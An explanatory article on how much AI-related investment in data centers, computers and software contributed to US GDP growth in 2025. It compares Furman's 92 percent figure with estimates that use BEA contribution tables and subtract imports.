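# AI capital expenditure as a share of US GDP growth in 2025

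## How Furman arrived at 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025

In 2025 US companies spent heavily on data centers, which house the servers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and on the computers and software that go into them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), reports that large technology firms' capital spending was more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of the year, compared with $245 billion in all of 2024. Economists' and banks' estimates of how much US economic growth came from this boom range from nearly all of it to very little.

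The best-known figure comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. He wrote on X on September 27, 2025, that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of the year but 92 percent of GDP growth. Everything else grew at an annual rate of 0.1 percent. The category covers computers, communications and other equipment, and software, including those not used for AI. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) brought Furman's post to a wider audience.

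In an interview that autumn, transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Furman called the 92 percent "a mechanical accounting exercise." He distinguished it from an estimate of how much the economy would have grown without data centers, in which case he expected other sectors to make up part of the loss. However, by the method that the government's statisticians recommend, the same category accounts for only about 66 percent of first-half growth.

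### The growth arithmetic

GDP is the value of everything produced within a country over some period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles it, adds it up from the side of the buyers:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumer spending. I is investment, which includes equipment, software, buildings, new housing and changes in the stock of unsold goods. G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. Imports carry a minus sign because the other terms already include foreign-made goods. For example, a server assembled in Mexico and installed in Virginia adds its full price to I, and subtracting M removes it from the total.

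Real GDP growth is the change in GDP after removing the effect of price changes. The BEA reports it as an annualized rate, which is how much real GDP would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace. In the second quarter of 2025, real GDP rose 0.9 percent, which compounds to 3.8 percent over four quarters.

To divide growth among the spending categories, economists use two simple formulas:

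contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × the category's own growth rate

share of growth = contribution ÷ GDP growth

A category's share of growth can therefore be very different from its share of GDP. Consumer spending is about 68 percent of US GDP, so when it grows by 1.5 percent it contributes about one percentage point. Information processing equipment and software, at 4 percent of GDP, has to grow by 25 percent to contribute as much. Carpinelli and colleagues put the category's annualized growth at 36 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 20 percent in the second. That averages 28 percent, so the category contributed about 1.1 points.

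GDP shrank at a 0.6 percent rate in the first quarter and grew at a 3.8 percent rate in the second, or about 1.6 percent on average. Dividing 1.1 by 1.6 gives roughly 70 percent. The research firm Evercore ISI also attributed 70 percent of first-half growth to the AI investment boom, without subtracting imported equipment.

The BEA publishes exact contributions, so the shortcut is unnecessary. The figures below are in percentage points at annual rates and come from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025), published on September 25, two days before Furman's post. The last column is the simple average of the two quarters.

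| | First quarter | Second quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 0.42 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| Information processing equipment and software | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Other fixed investment | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Change in inventories | 2.58 | −3.44 | −0.43 |
| Exports | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Imports | −4.70 | 5.03 | 0.17 |
| Government | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

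Equipment and software contributed 1.05 percentage points on average, or 66 percent of growth. The shortcut gives a slightly higher figure, mainly because of compounding. Growth of 8 percent in a quarter is a 36 percent annual rate, but four times 8 is 32.

Consumer spending also contributed 1.05 points, or 66 percent of growth. Two categories can each account for two-thirds of growth because shares can add up to more than 100 percent when other categories shrink, as inventories did here.

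### Where the 92 comes from

The 92 percent can be calculated from a BEA table that lists the size of each category in "chained 2017 dollars", which adjust for inflation using 2017 as the base year. It does not appear in the table of contributions in the same release. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, real GDP rose by $184.5 billion in chained dollars. Information processing equipment rose by $85.4 billion and software by $83.7 billion, for a total of $169.1 billion, or 92 percent of the increase in GDP.

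The rest of Furman's post also fits. Without the two categories, real GDP rises from $22,276 billion to $22,292 billion, an annual rate of 0.1 percent. At current prices, together they were 4.4 percent of GDP in the second quarter. Furman's description of the method in the Buyside Digest interview, "you can just add up what went into GDP", is loose, but it is consistent with adding and subtracting these dollar amounts.

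In a note under the same table, BEA cautions users against this calculation because chained-dollar amounts are a poor guide to a component's importance or contribution to growth when its prices move very differently from other prices. BEA refers users to the table of contributions instead.

Using chained 2017 dollars overstates software's share of GDP because, by the BEA's estimate, software prices have fallen since 2017 while prices in general have risen considerably. Businesses bought software at an annual rate of $746 billion in the second quarter of 2025, which converts to $864 billion in chained dollars, an increase of 16 percent. GDP converts from $30.5 trillion to $23.8 trillion, a decrease of 22 percent. The conversion raises the combined share of equipment and software in GDP from a little over 4 percent to about 6 percent, and raises their share of growth in about the same proportion,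 from 66 percent to 92 percent.

The "residual" line in the table is another sign that subtraction does not work. The BEA reports it because chained-dollar components do not sum to the chained-dollar total. Over the first half of 2025 the residual changed by $68 billion, more than a third of the increase in real GDP.

An older data vintage (the official figures as they stood on a given date) could in principle also produce 92 percent. In July 2025 the BEA had second-quarter growth at 3.0 percent and first-quarter growth at −0.5, which average about 1.2 percent, and 1.1 divided by 1.2 is 92 percent. But the July data also had less investment in the second quarter. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), information processing equipment contributed 0.11 points to second-quarter growth in that data, half of the later figure. CEPR, a Washington think tank, reported growth of 6.4 percent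 for intellectual property products, the category that includes software; by September the BEA had raised that to 15 percent. First-quarter computer purchases were somewhat stronger in the July data than in later data, but probably not by enough to offset the lower second-quarter investment. It would also be odd for Furman to use July's numbers two days after the BEA had replaced them. The chained-dollar table is a much more likely source, though only Furman's own worksheet could confirm it.

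The choice of method affects how weak the rest of the economy looks. A share of 92 percent means it barely grew, while a share of 66 percent means it added a little over half a percentage point to growth, which is still weak.

### A small and shifting denominator

Even the better number is sensitive to revisions because it divides by GDP growth, which was small. The BEA estimated first-half growth at about 1.2 percent in July, 1.4 percent in August and 1.6 percent in September. With the contribution of equipment and software fixed at 1.05 percentage points, its share of growth falls from 84 percent to 75 percent and then to 66 percent. The September revision came mostly from consumer spending on items such as transportation and financial services. New data on consumer spending can therefore lower the apparent share of AI investment by several percentage points even if AI investment itself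 hasn't changed.

The BEA continues to revise its growth estimates for years. The rates of −0.6 and 3.8 percent still stood in January 2026, when Carpinelli and colleagues used them. But the BEA's release of September 30, 2026 raised growth for the first quarter of 2026 from 2.1 to 2.5 percent, according to its running list of releases, *GDP Price Index* (2026). Both the 66 and the 92 are based on the September 2025 vintage of the data, so later revisions could change them.

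The formula works less well for single quarters. In the second quarter of 2025, equipment and software contributed 0.80 percentage points to GDP growth of 3.8 percent, a share of 21 percent. In the first quarter they contributed 1.30 points, but other components subtracted more and GDP shrank by 0.6 percent, so the formula gives minus 217 percent. That figure is meaningless because there was no growth to take a share of.

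Tariffs explain much of the unusual first quarter. Businesses rushed to import goods before the Trump administration's tariffs took effect, so imports rose at an annual rate of 38 percent, then fell at a rate of 29 percent in the second quarter. In principle, early importing should not change GDP, because goods subtracted as imports are also added to consumption, investment or inventories. In the recorded figures, however, imports took 4.70 percentage points off first-quarter growth and inventories added back only 2.58. Some of the gap may reflect buyers switching to foreign goods, and some may be goods that were counted in the trade statistics before they appeared in inventory records. The effect reversed in the second quarter, making growth look stronger.

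This is why the first half is a better period to use than either quarter alone. The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, recommended averaging the two quarters in *GDP Up 3% in Q2 But Just 1.3% in First Half*, which was based on the July data. The National Memo's *Trump's Weak Economy Grew 1.5 Percent In First Half Of 2025* repeated the advice when the 3.8 percent figure came out and excited some commentators.

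The rush may have inflated the numerator as well. CEPR thought the jump in computer investment in early 2025 was probably an effort to get ahead of tariffs. If that were the main cause, we would expect purchases to drop afterwards, but Carpinelli and colleagues report that computer investment grew at annualized rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters. Investment in other information processing equipment rose 43 percent in the first quarter and then fell 13 and 14 percent in the next two. So tariff timing probably raised total investment in information processing equipment in the first quarter, but mostly through equipment other than the computers and servers at the center of the AI boom.

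Including the third quarter lowers the share of growth from equipment and software to about 31 percent over the first three quarters, less than half of the first-half figure. GDP grew at a 4.4 percent rate in the third quarter, while growth in equipment and software slowed to about 5 percent. The category made up 4.4 percent of GDP, so it contributed about 0.24 points, or 5 percent of the quarter's growth.

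GDP growth fell to 0.5 percent in the fourth quarter, on the BEA's third estimate. With growth so low again, a contribution of 0.24 points would have been nearly half of the total, compared with a trivial share in the summer. For 2025 as a whole, Quartz reported growth of 2.1 percent on the BEA's March 2026 estimate, down from 2.8 percent in 2024. The investment boom looks less dramatic against an ordinary year of slightly slow growth than against the first half alone.

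### Did AI spending outpace the consumer?

Several banks and research firms made claims similar to Furman's. JPMorgan said that AI-related capital expenditure had contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth, "outpacing the US consumer as an engine of expansion". The chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management wrote in late September that, by one estimate, spending linked to data centers was adding about one percentage point. According to Lichtenberg, Renaissance Macro Research estimated in August that the data center buildout had added more dollars to GDP growth so far that year than consumer spending had, for the first time.

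All of these estimates are gross contributions, before subtracting imported equipment, and their definitions differ. Morgan Stanley's note covered data centers, for instance, while Furman's category includes every office computer and payroll program. The estimates cluster near one percentage point, which is some reassurance about the size of the numerator but not much independent evidence, since they all reflect the same surge in the same official data.

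Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted by Edwards (2025) in *AI spending added 0.5% to GDP growth*, had a lower figure. It estimated that AI-related spending added half a percentage point to growth in the first half, and put reported growth for that period at 1.1 percent. AI's share is still nearly half, again largely because total growth was low.

Renaissance Macro's claim that AI contributed more to growth than consumers did was reasonable in August, based on the July data. In those data, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of only about 1 percent in the first half, according to econjared. Consumer spending is 68 percent of GDP, so it contributed about 0.7 points to growth, and an AI contribution of about one point would have been larger. In September the BEA raised second-quarter growth in consumer spending from the July figure of 1.4 percent to 2.5 percent. On the revised figures, consumer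 spending and the whole equipment and software category contributed equally to growth in the first half.

Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, and investment in equipment and software contributed 1.3, 0.8 and about 0.2. Investment contributed much more than consumer spending in the first quarter, when households had nearly stopped increasing their spending. Consumer spending contributed about twice as much as investment in the second quarter and about ten times as much in the third.

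Renaissance Macro's phrase "for the first time ever" also needs qualifying, because technology investment had contributed more to growth than consumer spending in a weak quarter before the AI boom. In the first quarter of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, information processing equipment and software contributed 0.71 percentage points and consumer spending contributed 0.22, according to BEA's September 2025 figures. This doesn't refute the claim outright, because Renaissance Macro was comparing a longer period and a narrower kind of spending.

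## How imported chips and servers change the estimate

The United States imports most of the computers in its data centers. Economists who subtract those imports from the gross contributions estimate that AI's share of 2025 growth was between almost nothing and a quarter.

### One server in the accounts

AI data centers often use server racks with 72 Nvidia chips each. Carpinelli and colleagues put the price of one rack at about $3 million. If a company in Virginia buys a rack assembled in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, and GDP does not change.

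GDP subtracts imports only to cancel foreign output already counted in investment, so the subtraction doesn't mean that imports reduce production. If a Virginia company cancelled an order for an imported server rack, GDP would be the same. Imports can displace American production. If the company would otherwise have bought a rack made in Texas, for example, the loss appears in GDP as lower sales by the Texas factory.

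A data center also needs a building, wiring and cooling, and much of that work is domestic. Suppose companies spend $100 billion on data centers, with $80 billion going to computers and $20 billion to construction:

| | Spending ($ billion) | Imported share | Imports ($ billion) | Added to GDP ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 80 | 90% | 72 | 8 |
| Construction | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
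| Total | 100 | 74% | 74 | 26 |

Construction receives a fifth of the spending but accounts for more than two-thirds of the addition to GDP. The import shares are those that Furman (2026) assumed in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* for a later simulation.

*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, gives a similar figure for equipment, reporting that about 90 percent of high-tech equipment comes from abroad. It defines a gross import share, which is imports of such equipment divided by US investment in it, and a net share, which subtracts exports from imports first. Both are ratios of national totals, so they don't measure the imported content of a particular data center.

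The $26 billion adds to the level of GDP, but growth depends on the change from one period to the next. If companies spend $100 billion this year and $100 billion next year, data centers add $26 billion to GDP in both years and nothing to growth in the second. If spending instead rises to $150 billion next year with the same mix, GDP rises by $13 billion.

The example leaves out software, which made up about half of the first-half increase in Furman's category. American programmers write much of the software that American companies buy, so subtracting imported hardware doesn't reduce software's contribution. The net estimates differ in large part because they include different amounts of software.

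### From 92 percent to 28

Carpinelli and colleagues started with the official category Furman used, information processing equipment and software, and subtracted technology imports from its contribution to growth. Their import data come from the BEA, mainly its category for computers, peripherals and parts. Those imports were worth more than half of all US investment in information processing equipment and grew at annualized rates of 236, 47 and 24 percent in the first three quarters of 2025.

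More detailed customs data from Trade Data Monitor, a commercial provider, serve as a check. US server imports were worth almost twice as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in the same months of 2024, and came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

Net of imports, the category contributed almost 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The biggest change is in the first quarter, when the gross contribution was 1.3 points.

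The paper describes the average contribution as around 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months, but its rounded figures give 15 percent. The three contributions average 0.37 percentage points, and GDP growth averaged 2.5 percent. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even the largest numbers that round to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 would give only 17 percent.

For the first half alone, the average is 0.45 points out of 1.6, or 28 percent. Furman's figure for the same quarters and category was 92 percent. His use of chained dollars instead of the BEA's table of contributions accounts for 26 of the 64 percentage points between the two figures, and imports account for the other 38. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Evercore ISI's figure was 70 percent before subtracting imports and similar to theirs afterward.

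### The Federal Reserve staff method

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (July 2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen add up the contributions of four kinds of investment: software, data center construction, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. They then add the contribution of net exports (exports minus imports) of computers, peripherals and parts, which is usually negative. Others can update the calculation each quarter from public data.

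They calculate each contribution as share of GDP times growth, with a small correction for compounding. For trade there is one more step. Some imported computers go to households, and the BEA's trade tables don't say how many. So the authors scale down the trade figures by a weight:

w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

Capital goods are products, such as machinery and computers, that businesses use to produce other things. The weight is based on total US trade in capital and consumer goods, excluding cars and food, and is calculated separately for imports and exports. If the country imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, the estimate would include 60 percent of computer imports.

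The quarterly values for 2025, in percentage points at annual rates, come from the data page of the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). The totals and averages are simple sums and means of those values.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Computers and peripherals | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
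| Data center construction | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Power facilities | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gross contribution | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Net exports of computers | −0.49 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.61 | −0.28 |
| Net contribution | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

GDP growth averaged about 2.0 percent over the four quarters, so the net contribution was about 26 percent of growth. Software made up more than half of that contribution. Without software, the average net contribution falls to 0.21 points, or about a tenth of growth.

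For the first half of 2025, the Fed staff method gives a net contribution of 0.76 points, or 47 percent of growth, compared with 28 percent from Carpinelli and colleagues. Both gross figures are about one point, but the Fed staff method subtracts an average of 0.25 points for imports, while Carpinelli and colleagues subtract an average of 0.6.

The weight is probably one reason, because it reflects the mix of all US trade, including clothing and toys. Households buy laptops but not server racks, so the business share of computer imports in 2025 was probably higher than the weight implies. In that case, the Fed staff method subtracts too little. With a weight of 60 percent, chosen only for illustration, counting all computer trade would increase the average subtraction for 2025 from 0.28 to about 0.47 points. The net contribution would then be about 0.33 points, or 16 percent of growth, which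 is close to what the Bank of Italy figures imply.

Soto and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to identify AI investment in the national accounts. The software and computer categories include many ordinary office purchases, and power facilities include electrical infrastructure for factories and other users. The researchers leave out communications equipment because that category mixes data center networking gear with mobile phones and broadcast transmitters.

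### Why other net estimates differ

The real estate news site GlobeSt reported a January 2026 estimate by Prajakta Bhide, a strategist at the investment research firm MRB Partners. She found that AI-related components added about 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth on average over the first three quarters of 2025, or 0.4 to 0.5 points after subtracting imports of computers, semiconductors and telecom equipment. She put the net contribution at 20 to 25 percent of growth, but it would be 16 to 20 percent at the official growth rates that Carpinelli and colleagues used.

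Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) estimated in October 2025 that AI capital expenditure "net of tech imports" added about 0.3 percentage points to first-half GDP growth, or about 19 percent of the 1.6 percent growth rate. The firm's public summary doesn't list the categories it counted.

The lowest estimate comes from Goldman Sachs. The bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, spoke on January 8, 2026 at the Atlantic Council event *AI, supply chains, and trade resets* (2026). According to Gizmodo, he said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Futurism quotes him as saying the effect was "much smaller than is often perceived because most AI equipment is imported".

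His colleague Joseph Briggs told the Washington Post in February that the opposite view was "a very intuitive story" that may have kept people from looking more closely. The article, reproduced in The Lowdown Blog's *Goldman Sachs, Others, Say AI Contributed "Basically Zero" To 2025 US Economy* (2026), reports that economists at Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase also had estimates as low as zero. JPMorgan's asset management arm had published the gross figure of 1.1 points the previous September.

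Goldman had explained its calculation more fully in a September 2025 research note by Elsie Peng, Briggs and Sarah Dong. The note covers equipment, structures, intellectual property such as software and research, and net exports, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022*. Peng, Briggs and Dong estimated that AI had added $45 billion to officially measured GDP since 2022, or about 0.1 points of growth a year. They said that imports accounted for much of the surge in investment, and that some of those imports had probably come early to avoid tariffs. If AI's contribution in 2025 as a whole was close to the average since 2022, "basically zero" is a fair rounding of 0.1.

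A rough calculation with the Fed staff's numbers gives a similar result. Computers contributed an average of 0.45 points to growth in 2025. If 90 percent of that was imported, about 0.05 points remain. Data center construction, nearly all of it domestic, contributed 0.03 points. Together they come to about 0.07 points, or about 3 percent of growth. This suggests that "basically zero" is about right for data centers and the machines in them, although Goldman's calculation also included some intellectual property. The estimates near a fifth or a quarter of growth reach that level only by including software, some of which has nothing to do with AI.

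Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that zero is too low even on the official data, and estimates 0.4 points for 2025. It says the zero estimate omits buildings and non-computer equipment in data centers, as well as some spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment in intangible assets. The first omission is small on the Fed staff's figures, where construction and power facilities together contributed 0.05 points. The second could be larger, depending on how much of that spending is really for AI.

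| | Period in 2025 | Imports subtracted | Net contribution (points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters | Mainly computers, peripherals and parts | 0.4 | 15% (authors: about 20%) |
| Soto and colleagues | Full year | Computers, peripherals and parts, minus exports and scaled down | 0.5 | 26% |
| MRB Partners | First three quarters | Computers, semiconductors and telecom equipment | 0.4 to 0.5 | 20–25% |
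| Pantheon Macroeconomics | First half | "Tech imports" | 0.3 | 19% |
| Hatzius and Briggs | Full year | AI equipment | About 0 | About 0% |

The choice of period matters less here than it did for the gross figures, where adding the third quarter cut the share by more than half. The choice still changes Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate from 28 percent to 15 percent.

An imported server cancels out of real GDP only if the price indexes for investment and imports show the same change in its price. Suppose a company buys one imported server for $100 each quarter. If the investment index shows computer prices falling by 3 percent while the import index shows them rising by 1 percent, real investment rises by about $3 and real imports fall by about $1. Measured real GDP then grows by about $4, even though the company is buying the same server at the same price. If the indexes err in the opposite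 direction, the statistics understate growth.

Soto and colleagues use the BEA's inflation-adjusted series for each category, so any mismatch between the two affects their estimates, and probably those of Carpinelli and colleagues as well. Goldman's economists adjusted company revenues for price increases themselves. MRB's figures are for real GDP, but neither the GlobeSt report nor Pantheon's summary names a price index. This matters more now because import prices of computers and semiconductors have started to rise after a long decline, as Fiori and colleagues report.

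### Matching imports to investment

All of these estimates pair an investment category with an import category as if both covered the same goods, but the two overlap only partly. Subtracting all computer imports also subtracts the laptops that households buy, which were never counted in business investment, so the estimated net contribution is too low.

The estimate is too high if it leaves out other kinds of imported equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, who found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Computer hardware accounted for about half of these AI-related imports, and the rest included networking gear, electrical equipment and cooling systems. An estimate that counts investment in communications equipment but subtracts only computer imports will miss some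 of them.

More detailed trade data would be of limited help. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) found that recorded US imports of graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, were far below what Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. A likely reason is that most of the chips arrive inside servers or on graphics cards, which have other customs codes. Countries also classify the same products under different codes. The United States and Taiwan both reported about $13 billion of trade with each other in three AI-related codes in July 2025, but divided it differently among the three. The paper therefore adds the three codes together, which works for servers but still includes some products unrelated to AI.

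Timing can also distort these estimates. A server can cross the border in March but count as investment only in June, when a company takes delivery. In between, it should appear in inventories, which none of these estimates of AI investment include. The estimated net contribution is then too low in the first quarter and too high in the second. This probably happened in early 2025, when the rush to beat tariffs brought in equipment before it was needed. In the Fed staff's figures, trade offsets the whole contribution of computers in the first quarter and almost none of it in the second.

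Averaging over several quarters removes most of this error, but not at the end of the period. Computer imports jumped again in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the net contribution fell to 0.14 points. If some of those machines were still in storage at the end of the year, the full-year figure of 0.52 points is a little low. The rebound to 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026 is consistent with this, though most of the increase came from software.

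The hardest problem is how to count the income of US chip designers. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and companies such as TSMC manufacture them in Asia, so the price of a server imported from Mexico includes payment for American engineering. Suppose $1.5 million of the price of a $3 million rack is Nvidia's income from its US design work. The BEA subtracts the full $3 million as an import. For GDP to be correct, the $1.5 million has to be counted as a US export.

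Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the official statistics may not fully record this income as exports of services, which would make measured GDP too low. Even if the BEA records every dollar, the net estimates still understate what the AI boom contributed, because the export is recorded on a different line from computers and nobody adds it back. For this rack, the net estimate would be zero, while the true contribution is $1.5 million.

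Goldman is best known for its "basically zero" estimate, but its economists think the official figures leave out most of AI's effect. In a September note, they estimated AI's effect on "true GDP" by starting with the revenues of companies that supply AI infrastructure, then removing price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs. They arrived at $160 billion since 2022, or about 0.3 points of growth a year, three times the effect on measured GDP. They attribute the gap to the treatment of chips as intermediate inputs, which official GDP counts only when someone buys the finished product, according to Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. The $115 billion difference therefore reflects more than design income.

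Another way to avoid counting imports is to add up what American industries produce, which leaves out foreign-made servers. Carpinelli and colleagues did this for computer manufacturing, data processing and related information services, and computer systems design. The three industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 percent of first-half growth by their estimate. That is well above their 28 percent for investment net of imports, but it covers more than investment. More than half of the second-quarter contribution came from computer systems design, which includes a lot of ordinary IT consulting, and the total also includes cloud services running on data centers that companies built years ago.

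## What counts as AI investment and what the statistics miss

Furman's 92 percent covers all information processing equipment and software, but others have repeated it as a figure for AI. For example, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, puts AI investments at nearly 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

Axios points out that the national accounts have no category for AI, so economists have to infer its contribution from other investment and trade categories. AI's share of growth over the first three quarters of 2025 can range from 16 to 39 percent before subtracting imports, depending on which categories they add up.

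### Six stand-ins for AI

The table gives each category's average contribution to GDP growth over those three quarters, again before subtracting imports. GDP growth averaged 2.5 percent. Four of the figures come from the Federal Reserve staff data behind Soto and colleagues' estimate. The figures for research and development (R&D) and other equipment were calculated by subtracting known categories from larger totals.

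| Category | Contribution (points) | What it includes besides AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 0.40 | Office computers |
| Software | 0.37 | Payroll, accounting and other business programs |
| Research and development | about 0.17 | Research on drugs, cars and everything else |
| Data center buildings | 0.02 | Data centers for web hosting and storage |
| Power facilities | 0.02 | Electrical infrastructure for factories and utilities |
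| Other information processing equipment | 0.01 | Medical instruments, photocopiers, mobile phones |

The computers and peripherals category is the closest match to AI investment because it includes the servers that hold AI chips. However, it leaves out equipment, including some servers, that companies assemble themselves from parts (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*).

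The figure for other information processing equipment is small because later declines cancelled its first-quarter jump of about 0.4 points. Including this equipment hardly changes an estimate for all three quarters, but it raises one for the first half. By the BEA's method, Furman's category accounts for 66 percent of first-half growth, or 59 percent without this equipment.

Businesses invest about three times as much in software as in computers, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, so software contributed nearly as much to GDP growth even though it grew more slowly. Nobody knows how much of the growth in software investment was for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) says only that companies producing AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's output. If half of the 2025 growth in software investment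 was for AI, the Fed staff's estimate of AI's net contribution would be about 18 percent of the year's GDP growth instead of 26 percent.

Data center buildings are easier to identify. Brandsaas and colleagues report that spending on them rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first half of 2025. But most data center spending goes to the machines, so construction spending alone is a poor guide to growth. Many of the buildings also aren't mainly for AI. Carpinelli and colleagues think conventional services such as web hosting and databases probably still bring in most cloud revenue.

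The argument for including R&D is that training a model, like developing a new drug formula, creates something a company can use for years. If OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model and records the cost as R&D, the national accounts count it as investment. An insurance company's payment for ChatGPT to help its office staff counts as an ordinary business expense.

### How the choice changes the share

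Computers alone account for 16 percent of growth over the first three quarters of 2025. Adding software raises the share to 31 percent.

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, St. Louis Fed, 2026) gives a broader estimate of how much AI-related investment added to real GDP growth. It covers four categories, which Wells lists as information processing equipment, software, R&D and data center construction. Signal Briefing's *The AI-GDP measurement gap* (2026) reports the contribution as 1.30 percentage points in the first quarter, 0.48 in the third and an average of 0.97 over the first three quarters, which implies about 1.13 in the second. That average is 39 percent of the period's average GDP growth of 2.5 percent. In the third quarter the share was only 11 percent, because investment growth slowed while GDP grew by more than 4 percent.

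Equipment and software account for 0.78 of the 0.97 points, and data center construction for about 0.02. The rest, about 0.17, must be nearly all R&D. There is some reason to think that much of this R&D was for AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) estimates that computing for AI training and research in the United States was worth $110 billion in 2025, up from $45 billion in 2024. That increase is about 0.2 percent of GDP, as large as the whole contribution of R&D. Either AI accounted for most of the growth in R&D, or the official figures miss some of the training. The estimate is rough because it assumes that half of all AI computing goes to training and research.

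Rubinton and Patro also compared 2025 with the dot-com boom, the surge of investment in computers and the internet that ended in 2000. Similar categories contributed 0.81 percentage points to growth in 2000, so the 2025 contribution was about a fifth larger. Technology's share of growth was much smaller in 2000, at about 20 percent, mostly because GDP grew faster that year, by about 4 percent. The 2025 figure also includes purchases rushed through in the first quarter to beat tariffs, and neither figure subtracts imports. Subtracting them would probably narrow the gap, since companies in 2000 could still buy more computers made in the United States.

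In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (August 2026), ING's James Knightley compared three definitions using the same data. He measured growth from a year earlier, which is steadier than the annualized quarterly rate.

| Definition | Share of growth, second quarter of 2026 | Average over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All information processing equipment, software and data center construction | 50% | 47% |
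| Computers, peripherals and software | 44% | 43% |
| The narrower group, minus net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors | 36% | 37% |

Knightley prefers the last one. He assumes that most of the increase in computer and software spending is for AI, and lowers the figure slightly to "around a third".

The import adjustment looks small for equipment that comes mostly from abroad. Software explains part of this, and the price index may too. Knightley converts imports into real terms with a US producer price index for electronic components, and component prices have surged. If they rose faster than the server prices the BEA uses for investment, he understated the growth in real imports and subtracted too little. His charts also show investment in chained 2017 dollars. If he calculated the shares directly from those amounts, they overstate software in the same way Furman's 92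 percent does.

Higher figures still circulate. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, attributes 1.3 percentage points of roughly 2 percent cumulative growth over three recent quarters to AI investment, mostly software and computers.

### Counting only spending above an earlier trend

Another way to remove office computers is to estimate what companies would have spent on them anyway. Brandsaas and colleagues did this for computers and peripherals. They fitted a straight line to spending from 2015 to 2022, before data center construction took off, and extended it forward. They treated everything above the line as data center equipment:

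data center investment = (computer investment − trend) + data center buildings

The choice of trend affects the estimated amount of AI investment much more than its contribution to growth. Suppose computer investment rises from $200 billion to $300 billion in a year while the trend rises from $140 billion to $150 billion. Estimated spending on AI equipment, the excess over the trend, then rises from $60 billion to $150 billion. It makes up half of the second year's computer investment but nine-tenths of the increase, and growth depends on the increase. If the trend rose by $30 billion a year instead, AI spending would increase by $70 billion.

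Brandsaas and colleagues got similar trends when they ended the period in 2021 or 2023. Soto and colleagues point out that the trend line becomes a weaker guide over time to what companies would have bought otherwise. The method also counts laptops as data center equipment if companies buy unusually many of them, and it undercounts data center equipment if companies put off replacing laptops to pay for AI.

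Using construction plans, Brandsaas and colleagues projected that data center investment would rise from an annual rate of about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $180 billion at the end of 2025. The $120 billion increase is about 0.4 percent of GDP, before adjusting for prices or imports. Soto and colleagues' figures for computers and data center buildings together average 0.48 points in 2025, so removing the trend makes little difference. Brandsaas and colleagues also leave out software, which makes a far bigger difference. They thought its recent growth probably reflected uses of AI well beyond running data centers.

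### Why company capex doesn't measure the effect on GDP

News coverage often measures the boom by the capital expenditure of large technology companies, which was more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. At that pace, full-year spending would be about $367 billion, an increase of $122 billion from 2024, or 0.4 percent of GDP. That increase does not necessarily mean that these companies added 0.4 points to GDP growth.

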